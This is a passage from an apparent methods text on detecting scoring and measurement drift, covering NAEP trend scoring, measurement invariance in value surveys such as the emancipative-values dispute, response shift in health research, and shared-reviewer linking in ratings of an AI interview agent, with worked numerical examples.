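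Averaging scores assumes that the step from 0 to 1 equals the step from 1 to 2, which rubrics seldom justify. The 2025 study therefore also tried Cliff's d, an ordinal measure, which uses only the order of the scores. To calculate it, the analyst pairs every new score with every first-year score at the same level, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the new score is lower from the share in which it is higher. With only two possible scores, d equals the difference in means, so the choice of measure matters only on longer scales.

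Donoghue and Sgammato tested these statistics on simulated scores, where they knew whether drift had occurred. Each answer's hidden quality stayed the same on both occasions. They created drift by changing the question's difficulty, as if raters had become stricter or more lenient, or its discrimination, as if raters had begun to separate good answers from bad ones more or less sharply. They combined these changes with samples of 50 to 1,000 answers, scales of two to five levels, and the proportional, balanced and mixed designs. This gave 78,750 conditions, and they simulated each one 1,000 times.

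The paired tests, the t-test and an ordinal version based on d, controlled false alarms only with proportional samples. Balanced samples grossly inflated the false-alarm rate, and mixed samples mostly produced rates in between. The sampling design alone accounted for 40 percent of the variation in the t-test's rate. The statistics that treated each old score separately did not have this problem.

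| How the score levels are combined | False alarms, t-test version | Detection, t-test version | False alarms, ordinal version | Detection, ordinal version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted by frequency | 2.1–2.2% | 79% | 1.5–1.7% | 78% |
| Unweighted sum | 2.1–2.2% | 78% | 1.7–2.0% | 77% |
| Sum of squares | 1.6–1.8% | 77% | 1.2–1.6% | 75% |

The ranges cover the three sampling designs, and all are well below the 5 percent that researchers usually accept. Squaring prevents strictness at one score level from offsetting leniency at another, but only the squared versions ever produced clearly too many false alarms, in 14 conditions, 12 of which had samples of just 50 answers. The ordinal versions fit the nature of the scores better and lost very little power, which Donoghue and Sgammato see as a reason to use them. They add that the evenly spaced score levels in their study may have favoured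 the t-test.

For anyone who wants to measure a small trend, the average detection rate of 79 percent is a poor guide to the chance of catching a drift of 0.2 logits. The smallest change in difficulty that the study simulated was 0.5 on its scale, which corresponds to at least 0.6 logits and usually more. Washington State removed link questions that had moved by half as much. The average also combines nearly perfect detection of the largest changes with poor detection when only the discrimination had changed.

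### Retraining, rescoring and correcting the link

When trend scoring runs alongside the new scoring, a programme can act on the results before the scores are final. Under the rule in NCES's *t statistics*, raters stop work if t falls outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, and they wait until the trainer and the supervisor have agreed on a remedy. Usually the raters discuss some of the answers or repeat the training. Because the range is narrow, about 15 percent of comparisons where nothing is wrong produce a false alarm, and the sampling design can cause more. Donoghue and Sgammato report that NAEP uses a mixed design. In the example, raters whose scoring had not changed would get a t of about 2.4 with a mixed sample of 200, so they would have to stop work.

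NAEP's *Scoring Monitoring* describes how trainers consult subject specialists to find out whether the training needs improvement or particular raters need more guidance. Retraining only fixes later scores, so earlier answers may need rescoring. Raters must also pass a test on old answers before they start scoring. When pupils write a kind of answer that the scoring guide does not cover, NAEP adds a note on how raters handled it so that the next team can do the same.

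If the programme discovers the drift after scoring has finished, it can still keep the drift out of the trend. One option is to treat the question as two different questions, with separate parameters for each year, so that it no longer links the two years. NCES allows this for questions whose response curves differ markedly between assessments. In the most extreme cases, Donoghue and Sgammato write, a programme may have to drop the question.

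Removing questions from the link increases the linking error and can also narrow what the trend measures. If raters have drifted on all the written questions, removing those questions leaves only multiple-choice questions as anchors. Hill points out that the trend then excludes any change in pupils' achievement specific to written answers.

The other option is to use the rescored answers to correct the link. In the example of the character's motive, 80 percent of first-year answers and 74 percent of second-year answers got a 1. Suppose the second year's raters were stricter and would have given a 1 to only 68 percent of the first-year answers. The pupils then improved from 68 to 74 percent when judged by the same raters. In logits, the apparent change is −0.34 and the corrected change is +0.29. The analyst can make the correction by raising the question's difficulty by 0.63 logits for the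 second year before linking, or by using the new raters' scores for both groups of pupils.

Kim, Walker and McHale (2008), in *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests*, found that equating with anchors of rescored answers produced about as much error as equating with equivalent groups. That is a good result for programmes that cannot assign pupils to years at random. But the correction adds its own uncertainty. If the 68 percent comes from a balanced sample of 200 old answers, its margin of error is about six points either way, as large as the improvement it shows.

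Drift may often be too small to require rescoring old answers. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* summarises research from 2019 in which raters became slightly stricter over time on some aspects of essays and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect on pupils' results was less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. However, the company published this summary itself, and drifts in opposite directions may not cancel out as much elsewhere.

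### When raters have no rubric to follow

Trend scoring treats any systematic difference between the two years' scores as a fault because the raters are supposed to apply the same rubric in both years. McClellan and colleagues likewise ask whether raters apply the rubric consistently. Even if the first team misread the rubric and the second team reads it correctly, the results will show drift, and a programme that wants a continuous trend will have to correct for it.

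The anchor pairs in the candour study resemble rescored answers. A scoring supervisor who saw the candid share rise from 55 to 65 percent would therefore stop the work and retrain the autumn raters until the share returned to 55. This would be reasonable if the guidelines said how to weigh honesty against kindness and the autumn raters had ignored them. But if the developer only asked raters which reply they preferred, the supervisor has no standard to restore, and retraining would erase the change the study was meant to find.

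Many labelling projects have firm rules about factual errors but leave tone to the rater's preference. Trend scoring works for the judgements the rules cover. A developer could rescore pairs in which one reply contains a factual error and treat a changed choice as a lapse in applying the guidelines. Even on these pairs, the old and new choices will not match perfectly, because people do not always give the same preference twice.

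Regression to the mean affects preference labels with or without a rubric. A developer might choose as anchors the pairs on which spring raters most favoured candour, because those seem the clearest. Suppose 20 raters judged each pair, the average candid share was 55 percent, and the pairs' true shares have a standard deviation of 10 points. Sampling only 20 raters adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so more than half of the variance between pairs is noise. Pairs with a candid share of 80 percent in the spring would average about 66 percent in the autumn, even if nobody had changed their mind. The developer can avoid this false decline by choosing anchors for their content, or by collecting fresh spring judgments on the chosen pairs and using only those as the baseline.

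## Surveys of values: testing whether questions keep their meaning

In attitude surveys, respondents say how far they agree with a statement, and again there is no rubric for rescoring their answers. If agreement rises between two rounds, researchers have to work out whether people's values have changed or the statement has come to mean something else to them. To do this, they ask several questions about the same value and compare how the answers relate to one another in each round.

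Suppose the developer in the candour study also shows raters three statements in each round and asks how far they agree, from 1 to 7. An AI system should point out flaws in people's work (A), correct their mistakes about facts (B) and give them bad news plainly (C). The usual model for such answers is the factor model:

answer = intercept + loading × latent value + error

The latent value is a person's support for candour. The intercept is the average answer among people whose latent value is zero, and the loading is how many points the answer rises when the latent value rises by one unit. The error covers everything else that affects an answer, such as a misread word. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers fit this model to several groups at once, such as countries or survey rounds. It distinguishes four levels of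 measurement invariance, depending on which parameters the groups share.

| Level | What the groups share | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions reflect the same latent value | Nothing yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How the value relates to other things, such as age |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Also the groups' average values |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Nothing further |

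Equal loadings mean that a unit of support for candour is the same size in both rounds, so a researcher can test whether support rises more steeply with age in the autumn round. Comparing averages also requires equal intercepts, because two thermometers with the same size of degree can still have different zero points. Most studies don't test for strict invariance because it adds nothing to comparisons of latent values. It matters for correlations between raw scores, though, because they get weaker when answers contain more error.

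### How a shifted intercept passes for a changed value

In the table below, the average support for candour is zero in the spring. The last two columns show two possible changes by the autumn. In one, support rises by 0.2 units. In the other, nobody's support changes, but statement C gains 0.6 points, perhaps because a news story has made "bad news" sound less grave.

| Statement | Loading | Spring average | Autumn, support up 0.2 | Autumn, intercept of C up 0.6 |
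|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.20 | 4.00 |
| B | 0.8 | 4.50 | 4.66 | 4.50 |
| C | 1.2 | 3.80 | 4.04 | 4.40 |
| All three | 1.0 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.30 |

The average of the three statements shows the same increase in both cases, but the answers to the individual statements differ. A real rise in support should move each answer in proportion to its statement's loading, and a test of scalar invariance checks for this pattern.

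The test can't detect intercepts that shift in the same pattern as a real change. If the intercepts rose by 0.20, 0.16 and 0.24 points, the results would be identical to those of a real increase of 0.2 units. A general tendency to agree more might add 0.2 points to every statement, which differs from the pattern of a real increase by at most 0.04 points. A survey of 1,000 people per round would rarely detect that difference. The factor model therefore doesn't solve the problem of drift that all anchors share.

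For choices and ordered ratings, thresholds take the place of intercepts. Proust-Lima, Philipps and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling repeated self-reported outcome data*, use a model of this kind:

P(answer in category k or lower) = Φ((threshold above k − latent value) / σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance into a probability, and σ is the standard deviation of the error. A smaller σ means a higher discrimination. A seven-point statement has six thresholds, while a choice between two answers, such as an anchor pair, has one. In this model, scalar invariance requires equal thresholds. Comparing thresholds can reveal changes that an average hides. For example, if autumn raters avoid the ends of the scale, the outer thresholds move apart while the middle ones stay where they were.

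### Testing one level at a time

Researchers fit a series of models, each adding a restriction to the one before. The first lets every group have its own loadings and intercepts, the second makes the loadings equal across groups, and the third makes the intercepts equal as well. Each restriction worsens the fit or leaves it unchanged, so researchers have to decide how much worse is too much.

Researchers traditionally decide with a chi-square difference test, but in large samples it rejects models over trivial differences. Most researchers therefore look at changes in fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the questions are unrelated, and values near 1 indicate good fit. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and the standardised root mean square residual (SRMR) measures how far the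 predicted correlations are from the observed ones. For both, low values indicate good fit. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) gives the customary limits, which come from simulations Chen published in 2007. With more than 300 respondents, researchers reject metric invariance if the CFI falls by more than 0.01 and either the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or the SRMR by more than 0.03. The limits for scalar invariance are the same except that the SRMR may rise by only 0.01.

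These limits measure fit, not the bias in the trend. A small loss of fit may come with a bias that matters when trying to detect a small change, and a large loss may come from shifts that cancel out. A model with a single latent value measured by three questions always fits perfectly at the configural level, because it has as many free parameters as there are variances and covariances to explain. The three statements on candour would therefore pass that test even if they didn't measure a common value.

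Full scalar invariance is rare in survey data, so researchers have developed weaker requirements. In 1989, Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed partial invariance, under which averages are comparable if at least two questions keep their loadings and intercepts. In the second autumn above, the analyst would give statement C a separate intercept for each round, and statements A and B would correctly show no change in support. Leitgöb and colleagues report that two such questions were not enough in some simulations, but were enough under various conditions in a more detailed one from 2019. These two questions are the equivalent of anchor items in a test, and the analyst again has to know which ones they are.

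Approximate invariance lets every parameter differ slightly between groups. The analyst fits a Bayesian model with the prior assumption that these differences average zero and have a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, 95 percent of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero, and with a variance of 0.05, within about 0.44. The method works well when many small differences cancel out. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that when differences are large or systematic, the prior pulls the deviating parameters towards the average and distorts the stable ones.

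Alignment, which Asparouhov and Muthén introduced in 2014, assumes instead that most parameters are the same and a few differ a lot. It starts from the configural model, which leaves the groups' averages undetermined, and chooses the averages that minimize non-invariance. The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so it favors one large difference over several small ones. In the second autumn, an average of 0 leaves a single difference of 0.6, with a penalty of 0.77. An average of 0.2 would leave differences of −0.20, −0.16 and +0.36, with a total penalty of 1.45, so alignment picks 0. The idea resembles robust linking. The model fits exactly as well as the configural model whatever averages are chosen, so a good fit can't confirm that they are right. Alignment can still be useful where stricter methods fail. For one scale in the World Values Survey that had failed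 the scalar test, Sokolov (2021) concluded that alignment could recover the countries' averages quite precisely.

### The dispute over emancipative values

The World Values Survey has studied people's values in about a hundred countries since 1981. Christian Welzel, a political scientist, combined twelve of its questions into an index of emancipative values with four components. Autonomy concerns the qualities children should learn, equality concerns women and men, choice concerns whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce can be justified, and voice concerns priorities such as protecting freedom of speech. Researchers have used the index to explain democracy, tolerance and violence.

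José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) tested whether the index is comparable across countries. Sokolov's *The Index of Emancipative Values* (2018) recounts that their calculation for all 98 countries never reached a solution, and they presented results for only four of Welzel's cultural zones. Their findings cast doubt on both the emancipative values index and a companion index of secular values. Maksim Rudnev writes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that his own models with Hermann Dülmer also did not converge, because there was too much non-invariance.

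Boris Sokolov extended the test to all ten cultural zones, and the index failed even the configural level. In several zones the calculation converged only after he left out some questions. In every zone at least one question had a standardised loading below 0.30, the usual minimum, and some loadings were negative. The problem may be partly due to the method. The questions on autonomy and voice ask people to rank or select priorities, so putting one higher pushes another lower, and ordinary factor analysis doesn't allow for this. But equality, which is measured on ordinary agreement scales, also failed.

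Only choice had strong loadings everywhere. With exact equality, its CFI fell from 1.000 in the configural model to 0.911 with equal loadings and 0.557 with equal intercepts. Both drops exceeded the limit of 0.01. The perfect configural score means little because choice has only three questions. When Sokolov allowed approximate invariance with a variance of 0.01, choice passed across the ten zones if the question on divorce fixed the scale but failed if the question on homosexuality did. All versions passed when he raised the variance to 0.05. He concluded that researchers can compare countries on choice but shouldn't compare them on the whole index.

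In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), Welzel and Ronald Inglehart, who founded the survey, disputed the standard itself. They argued that researchers should judge an index mainly by its external linkage, meaning how well it relates to other variables in the ways theory predicts, and not by whether its questions correlate with each other. They pointed out that choice and voice correlate at only 0.22 among individuals but at 0.62 among country averages, and considered the weak correlation within countries irrelevant to comparisons between them. In a reply that Rudnev published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), Welzel complained that demanding coherence among questions leads scholars to disqualify constructs with "meaningful, important and powerful" external linkages.

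Sokolov answered with two simulations. In the first, he randomly assigned 100,000 simulated people to 100 countries and gave them two attitudes that correlated at about 0.25. Adding country-level errors that were similar for both attitudes raised the correlation between country averages to 0.55, much like the figures for choice and voice. However, random assignment left almost no real differences between his countries, so small errors could dominate the averages. Errors of the same size would matter less among real countries, which differ a great deal.

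His second simulation is harder to dismiss. It had three related attitudes, two of which raised an outcome while the third lowered it. An index that averaged all three still predicted the outcome well, with a standardised effect of 0.445, and would have passed a test of external linkage. A researcher who relied on the index would not have learned that one of the attitudes lowered the outcome.

### Whether scale ends create non-invariance

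In *Non-invariance* (2023, first published online in 2021), Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues called non-invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes. They argue that much of it comes from the arithmetic of closed-ended scales, not from cultural differences in how people understand questions. When nearly everyone in a country gives the lowest possible answer, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything.

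Suppose, for example, that a yes-or-no question has the same threshold in two countries and its log-odds rise equally with the latent value in both. In the first country, an average person has a 50 percent chance of saying yes, and someone one logit higher has a 73 percent chance, a gain of 23 points. In the second, where an average person has a 5 percent chance, the same step adds less than 8 points. The linear factor model will give a loading about a third as large in the second country, although people in both countries understand the question in the same way.

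The argument is right about straight-line models, but the threshold model is designed for this situation and would show the two countries as equal, apart from sampling error. Sokolov's test of the full index allowed for ordered categories, so scale ends can't easily explain why it failed. His approximate tests of choice are more open to the objection, because the software treated answers on a ten-point scale as continuous, and in most countries these answers pile up at 1 or cluster at a few points. The countries that fitted worst were all Muslim-majority ones, where acceptance of homosexuality was only weakly connected to acceptance of abortion and divorce. Sokolov attributes this to religion, since Islamic law treats homosexuality as a crime but allows abortion and divorce under some circumstances. If nearly everyone there chose 1 for homosexuality, the crowding at the end of the scale could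 have produced at least part of this pattern.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically incorrect. One disagreement is about what an index is. In a reflective model, the value causes the answers, so the answers should be correlated. In a formative model, researchers define the index as a combination of parts that needn't be correlated, such as rent and bread prices in a cost-of-living index. Welzel and colleagues regard their index as formative, which would make the tests largely irrelevant. Meuleman and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for this and ignore how hard such an index is to validate.

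They also argue that external validation already assumes comparability. A correlation between countries' scores and their level of democracy can be read as intended only if the scores mean the same thing in each country. Fischer, Poortinga and colleagues, in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a middle position. They agree that narrow use of the factor model can mislead when the data violate its assumptions, but show that results can match a theory and still contain systematic bias. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert, in *Against the Mainstream*, stand by their claim and offer a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on closed-ended scales produce non-invariance.

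The practical effect of this can be modest. Sokolov compared simple country averages on choice with averages from his model in four survey waves, and the two correlated at 0.82 to 0.94. When he related choice to people's willingness to fight for their country, using the simple averages overstated the strength of the link by about 13 percent. An error of that size would hardly change how countries compare overall, but it could easily hide a small change between two survey rounds or make one appear where there was none.

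### The same questions in successive rounds

Questions usually keep their meaning better over time within a country than between countries. Ippel, Gelissen and Moors, in *Investigating longitudinal and cross cultural measurement Invariance of Inglehart’s short post-materialism scale*, examined four survey priorities over about 20 years in ten Western European samples. The scale stayed comparable over time in all except Denmark, but it was not comparable between countries. Two rounds in the same population also tend to have similar averages, which makes the arithmetic problem that worries Welzel less likely to arise.

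Zercher and colleagues tested measurement invariance across rounds and countries together. In the European Social Survey, respondents rate how similar they are to a person described to them. Three of the descriptions measure universalism, here meaning wanting equal treatment for everyone, listening to people who are different, and caring for nature. The study covered 173,071 respondents from 15 countries in six rounds between 2002 and 2012, giving 90 country-round combinations. The exact test allowed comparisons among only 37 of these, even with one intercept free to vary, while the approximate test, with a variance of 0.05, allowed comparisons among 73.

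In Poland, universalism appeared to rise considerably between 2002 and 2012 according to simple averages, but the approximate model showed no difference. In Ireland, the simple averages showed no change, but the model showed a slight rise. Zercher and colleagues conclude that the simple averages are biased, because only the approximate model fitted the data acceptably. The fit was only narrowly acceptable. Their measure of fit should be around 0.5 for a good model and not too close to zero, and it reached 0.052 after they had freed some parameters and dropped 17 combinations.

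The allowance for small differences is also large compared with a trend. If the intercepts of three questions each have a variance of 0.05 between rounds, their average has a standard deviation of √(0.05/3), or 0.13 points on a six-point scale. This is a linking error like PISA's, and surveying more Poles would not reduce it. The model's estimate of no change in Poland is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although it shows that the apparent increase depends on treating all three questions as stable.

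Some of the change that the model removed from the Polish result might have been a change in values. When the model removes an increase, it attributes the higher answers to the questions instead of the value. If Poles had come to care more about nature while their views on listening to others stayed the same, the model could treat the question about nature as the deviating one, even though caring for nature is part of universalism as the survey defines it.

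### Response shift in quality-of-life research

Health researchers have studied this problem because patients adapt to illness. Someone whose health has become much worse may rate their quality of life almost as highly as before. In 1999, Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz set out a theory of this change in how people answer, which they called response shift, and divided it into three kinds. In recalibration, patients change their internal standard, so they might now rate as moderate a pain they once rated as severe. In reprioritisation, they change how much each part of life matters to them, as when family becomes more important than fitness. In reconceptualisation, they change what they mean by quality of life, which might now include faith.

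Frans Oort proposed in 2005 that a factor model could separate changes in how patients understand the questions or judge their health from a real change in health. The model compares the same patients' answers on two occasions and represents each kind of change in a different part of its structure.

| What changes between occasions | Interpretation in Oort's model |
|---|---|
| Which questions reflect the latent variable | Reconceptualisation |
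| The size of the loadings | Reprioritisation |
| The intercepts | Recalibration that moves all answers the same way |
| The error variances | Recalibration that affects some answers more than others |
| The average of the latent variable | Real change |

Researchers first fit a model without restrictions across the two occasions and then one in which all the measurement parameters stay equal. If the second fits clearly worse, they look for the parameters responsible and free them one at a time. The latent averages in the final model give the real change. The change in the average answer to one question then splits into three parts, where ν is the intercept, λ the loading, α the latent average, and the numbers mark the occasion:

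change = (ν₂ − ν₁) + (λ₂ − λ₁)α₂ + λ₁(α₂ − α₁)

A survey question might ask patients to rate their physical condition from 0 to 10. Before an operation, the question has an intercept of 6.0 and a loading of 1.0, and the patients' latent average is 0. Afterwards, the intercept is 6.5, the loading is 0.6, and the other questions show that the latent average has fallen to −1. The average answer falls only from 6.0 to 5.9. According to the formula, 0.5 points of recalibration and 0.4 points of reprioritisation have offset most of a real decline of 1.0 points.

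The sizes of the first two parts depend on where the analyst puts the zero of the latent scale, which is a convention. If the analyst puts it two units lower, the latent averages become 2 and 1, and the intercepts become 4.0 and 5.3. The predicted answers and the real decline stay the same, but recalibration now accounts for a rise of 1.3 points, and reprioritisation for a fall of 0.4 points instead of a rise. Once a loading has changed, the difference between two intercepts depends on the choice of zero, so researchers test loadings before intercepts.

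Proust-Lima and colleagues use the threshold model to handle response shift in a study of depressive symptoms among patients waiting for a kidney transplant. Patients joined the study after different periods on the waiting list, so the model treats time as continuous instead of assuming that everyone answers at the same times. It can also give each of the seven questions its own shift over time. These shifts must add up to zero across the questions, because the model couldn't otherwise separate them from a change in depression. If patients became more willing to admit to every symptom, their estimated depression would therefore rise.

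### When the failed test is the finding

Sokolov argued that the weak loading for homosexuality reflects a substantive difference rather than a fault in the survey, because many people in Muslim-majority countries do not see acceptance of homosexuality as part of the same freedom as divorce and abortion. The difference is still a departure from invariance in the model. If the same loading had changed in one country over twenty years, the change might have been the survey's most interesting finding about that country's values.

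The terms from response-shift research can mislead here, because a loading measures how closely people's answers follow the differences between them on the latent value, not how important something is to them. Suppose all raters in the candour study came to care more about candour on medical questions, by the same amount. The threshold for those pairs would fall while the loading stayed the same. This would count as recalibration in Oort's scheme, although in ordinary language the raters' priorities would have changed. The loading would rise if only the raters who already favoured candour became stricter about medical questions. Either of these could be a change in values, and so could a change in the pattern of loadings, if raters came to think of candour about health and candour about taste as two different things.

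In the following example, the candour study has three anchor pairs on different subjects.

| Subject of the pair | Candid share, spring | Candid share, autumn | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worrying lump | 60% | 80% | +0.98 |
| A novel | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| A haircut | 50% | 30% | −0.85 |

The average candid share is 55 percent in both rounds. If the loadings are equal, robust linking and alignment would both estimate no change in support for candour and treat the pairs about the lump and the haircut as having drifted. A developer who accepted this would discard the main result, that raters now want more candour about health and less about haircuts. If that change is real, a reward model trained on the autumn labels should learn it.

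The apparent change in raters' values might not be real, because a new guideline that told raters to take medical risks seriously and be gentle about appearance could produce the same table. The loadings and thresholds can't show whether a change came from the raters' values or from the instrument, so a failed test alone doesn't justify calling the change a measurement failure. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat every failed test as a discovery about values, in which case a researcher could never find a fault in a questionnaire.

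A bridge study like NAEP's can separate the two. If autumn raters who receive the spring instructions also choose the candid answer 80, 55 and 30 percent of the time, the new instructions are not the cause. The developer can then ask some raters to explain their choices. Leitgöb and colleagues describe a version of this for online surveys, called web probing, in which respondents say in their own words what they had in mind. An explanation such as "a delay could cost her life" suggests that the choice reflects the rater's values, while "the guidelines say so" suggests that it reflects the instrument. Bringing back some of the spring raters would help rule out a change in the mix of people.

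The developer should also decide before the autumn round which subjects belong to candour and how much weight each gets. This borrows from Welzel's formative approach and allows a fixed index of choices, like a price index with a fixed basket of goods. The index doesn't need equal loadings, because it measures only how often people chose candour on these subjects. It doesn't show why they did, and a change in the instructions would affect it as much as any other measure. In the example it would also stay at 55 percent, so the developer would have to publish the results for each subject next to it.

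To test the loadings, a project needs each rater to judge several anchor pairs, because a loading comes from how one person's answers to different questions go together. If each rater judges only one pair, the project can see whether the candid share has moved on each subject, but not whether the raters who want candour about a lump are still the ones who want it about a novel.

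## Ratings of a deployed AI interviewer: linking rounds through shared raters

Companies that check an AI product every few weeks usually judge new outputs each time, but they may employ some of the same raters, who can link the rounds. Liu Zhang and Mark Esposito use such a link in *Reliability of AI Agents*, an October 2026 working paper about Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment company micro1.

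Reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of interviews Zara conducted between March and August 2026, in 14 batches about two weeks apart. They checked each recording against nine groups of criteria, such as latency (how long Zara takes to respond), speech pacing and conversation structure. Zhang and Esposito average the nine scores into an index, which they express in standard deviations (SD). No recording appeared in more than one batch. In the largest batch, which had 335 recordings, one reviewer scored 188 and another scored 147, so each recording apparently had a single reviewer.

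Reviewer A worked on every batch and was the only reviewer until 21 May. Reviewer B joined with the 21 May batch and took roughly half of the recordings from then on. Reviewer C scored only 47 recordings, all in the 21 May batch.

Esposito is chief economist at micro1, according to *Professor Mark Esposito*, a faculty profile from the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government. The main result, that micro1's product improved once the analysis allowed for a strict new reviewer, benefits his employer, so its assumptions deserve a close look.

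### How a shared reviewer connects two batches

The model has three parts:

score = state of the agent in the batch + reviewer severity + noise

A strict reviewer has a negative severity here. Two reviewers who score the same batch are judging the same agent, so the difference between their averages estimates the difference in their severity. When one reviewer scores two batches, that reviewer's severity cancels out of the comparison, and what remains is the change in the agent. Here is an invented example with three batches:

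| Batch | Reviewer A's average | Reviewer B's average | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | none | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | none | −0.3 | −0.3 |

A's scores rise by 0.3 between the first two batches, and B's rise by 0.2 between the last two, so the agent has improved by 0.5. The raw average falls by 0.3 because a strict reviewer has replaced a lenient one.

Without the second batch, A's 0.0 and B's −0.3 could mean that the agent got worse, that B is stricter, or both. A rating design is connected if a chain of shared reviewers links every batch to every other. Economists use the same idea to separate the effects of workers and firms on wages, where people who change jobs provide the connection. Exams often lack such a connection. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes the common case in which different sets of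 raters mark the essays of different groups of candidates.

Zara's batches have a stronger connection than the example, because A scored all 14 and B overlapped with A in nine.

### The improvement that a new reviewer hid

Reviewer B scored the same batches 0.79 SD lower than reviewer A. The raw scores rose by only 0.002 SD a month. After adjusting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 SD a month, with a standard error of 0.021. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 SD a month.

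The change from 9 May to 10 August shows how the two effects cancelled. A scored the whole May batch, while B scored 112 of the 260 recordings in the August batch, or 43 percent. B's severity therefore lowered the August average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 SD. The adjusted state of the agent rose by 0.48 SD in the same period, but the raw average rose by only 0.13 SD. (The parts differ from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.)

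B's strictness varied by criterion. B scored latency 1.40 SD lower than A but conversation structure only 0.13 SD lower, and the two reviewers agreed about whether the video froze. They differed mainly on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B also flagged critical failures less often than A, by 2.2 percentage points within the same batches. Correcting every criterion by 0.79 SD would leave latency scores too low and conversation structure scores too high, and the company might fix the wrong problem.

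The adjustment also requires that the two reviewers get equally hard recordings on average. Suppose B's recordings were 0.2 SD harder on average than A's, and each reviewer took half. A, who had scored recordings of every kind until May, would now have a set 0.1 SD easier than average. A's scores would rise by 0.1 SD even if the agent hadn't improved, and so would the adjusted results, which are on A's scale. The trend in A's scores alone would contain the same error, so it can't be used to check for it.

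### A gap that was not quite constant

The model gives each reviewer one severity for the whole period. Zhang and Esposito tested this assumption by calculating the gap between B and A in each of the nine batches both reviewers rated. B was stricter in every batch, by 0.53 to 0.90 SD. Their test statistic, Q, takes the squared difference between each batch's gap and the pooled gap, divides it by the sampling variance of that batch's gap, and sums the results. If the true gap were constant, Q should be around 8. It was 19.0, and chance would produce a value that high only about 1.5 percent of the time, so the test rejects an exactly constant gap.

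The gap between the reviewers was narrowest, at 0.53 SD, in the batch of 1 June, when B scored 51 percent of the recordings. We can't tell from the gap whether B was unusually lenient that fortnight or A was unusually strict. The standard correction of 0.79 SD makes the agent look about 0.13 SD too good if B was lenient, and about 0.13 SD too bad if A was strict.

An error of this size matters little compared with a rise of 0.48 SD. Zhang and Esposito found no trend in the gap. They consider constant severity a good approximation for estimating change over months, but a poor one for estimating the level of a single batch.

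### When both reviewers drift together

If A and B had both become more lenient by 0.1 SD a month, the gap between them would have stayed the same, and the adjusted scores would have risen by about as much as they did even if Zara had not improved. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they can't distinguish a drift in both reviewers' standards from a change in the agent. They assume no such drift occurred, which they consider plausible because the rubric and the trainers who did the reviewing stayed the same.

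Linking through shared raters assumes that the raters stay stable, so a shift they all share is counted as a change in whatever they are rating. PISA's common-item link has a similar weakness, because it assumes that the questions stay stable and counts a shared shift as a change in the students. More recordings would not help in Zara's case, just as testing more students does not reduce PISA's linking error.

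Support tickets provide some evidence, separate from the scores, that the improvement was real. Tickets about interviews increased, but more slowly than tickets about technical issues or the estimated number of interviews. They fell by about 10 percent a month relative to technical tickets and about 7 percent a month relative to interviews. The ticket records begin only in May, and many candidates who have a bad interview never complain, so the tickets support the direction of the trend but not its size.

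The timing of the improvement is harder to explain. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 SD, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last recorded update to the product. Zhang and Esposito suggest a delayed effect of that update, an unrecorded change, or a different mix of candidates. The jump also came just after B had joined. If A alone had become more lenient, the gap between the reviewers should have widened, but it narrowed slightly. If both had relaxed their standards after discussing them, however, the scores would look the same as if Zara had improved.

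### What repeated recordings would add

To separate these explanations, the company could mix a random sample of March recordings into the August batch and have A score them again without knowing which they are, as in trend scoring. If A now scored them 0.2 SD higher, 0.2 SD of the apparent improvement would come from A's greater leniency. Zhang and Esposito's smoothed estimate of the total rise from March to August would then shrink from 0.53 SD to 0.33 SD.

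A sample of 200 repeated recordings would be enough to detect a drift that accounts for half of the improvement, but not one that accounts for a tenth of it. Scores for different interviews in the same batch have a standard deviation of about 0.89. If A's two scores for the same recording correlated at 0.7, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.89 × √(2 × 0.3), or 0.69. With 200 recordings, the estimate of A's drift would then have a margin of error of about ±0.1 SD.

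If A and B scored some of the same recordings within each batch, that would solve the other problem, because a difference between their scores on those recordings could not be due to one of them having harder recordings. It would not reveal a drift they shared, because both scores would come from the same fortnight.

Statistical models that let rater severity change over time still need repeated material. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) assumes that a rater's severity on one day is close to their severity the day before. In simulations with two raters per essay, this assumption reduced the average error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. To test the model on real data, Uto had ten raters score 134 essays over four days, with each rater getting the essays in a different random order. The essays were therefore about equally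 good each day on average, so a steady fall in a rater's marks would suggest growing severity.

A company can't randomize the order of its recordings over five months, because the August interviews haven't happened yet in March. If a model let both reviewers' severities change freely from batch to batch, its predicted scores would be the same if both reviewers were 0.1 SD more lenient and the agent were 0.1 SD worse. Spreading old recordings through the later batches would remove this ambiguity.

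### The many-facet Rasch model

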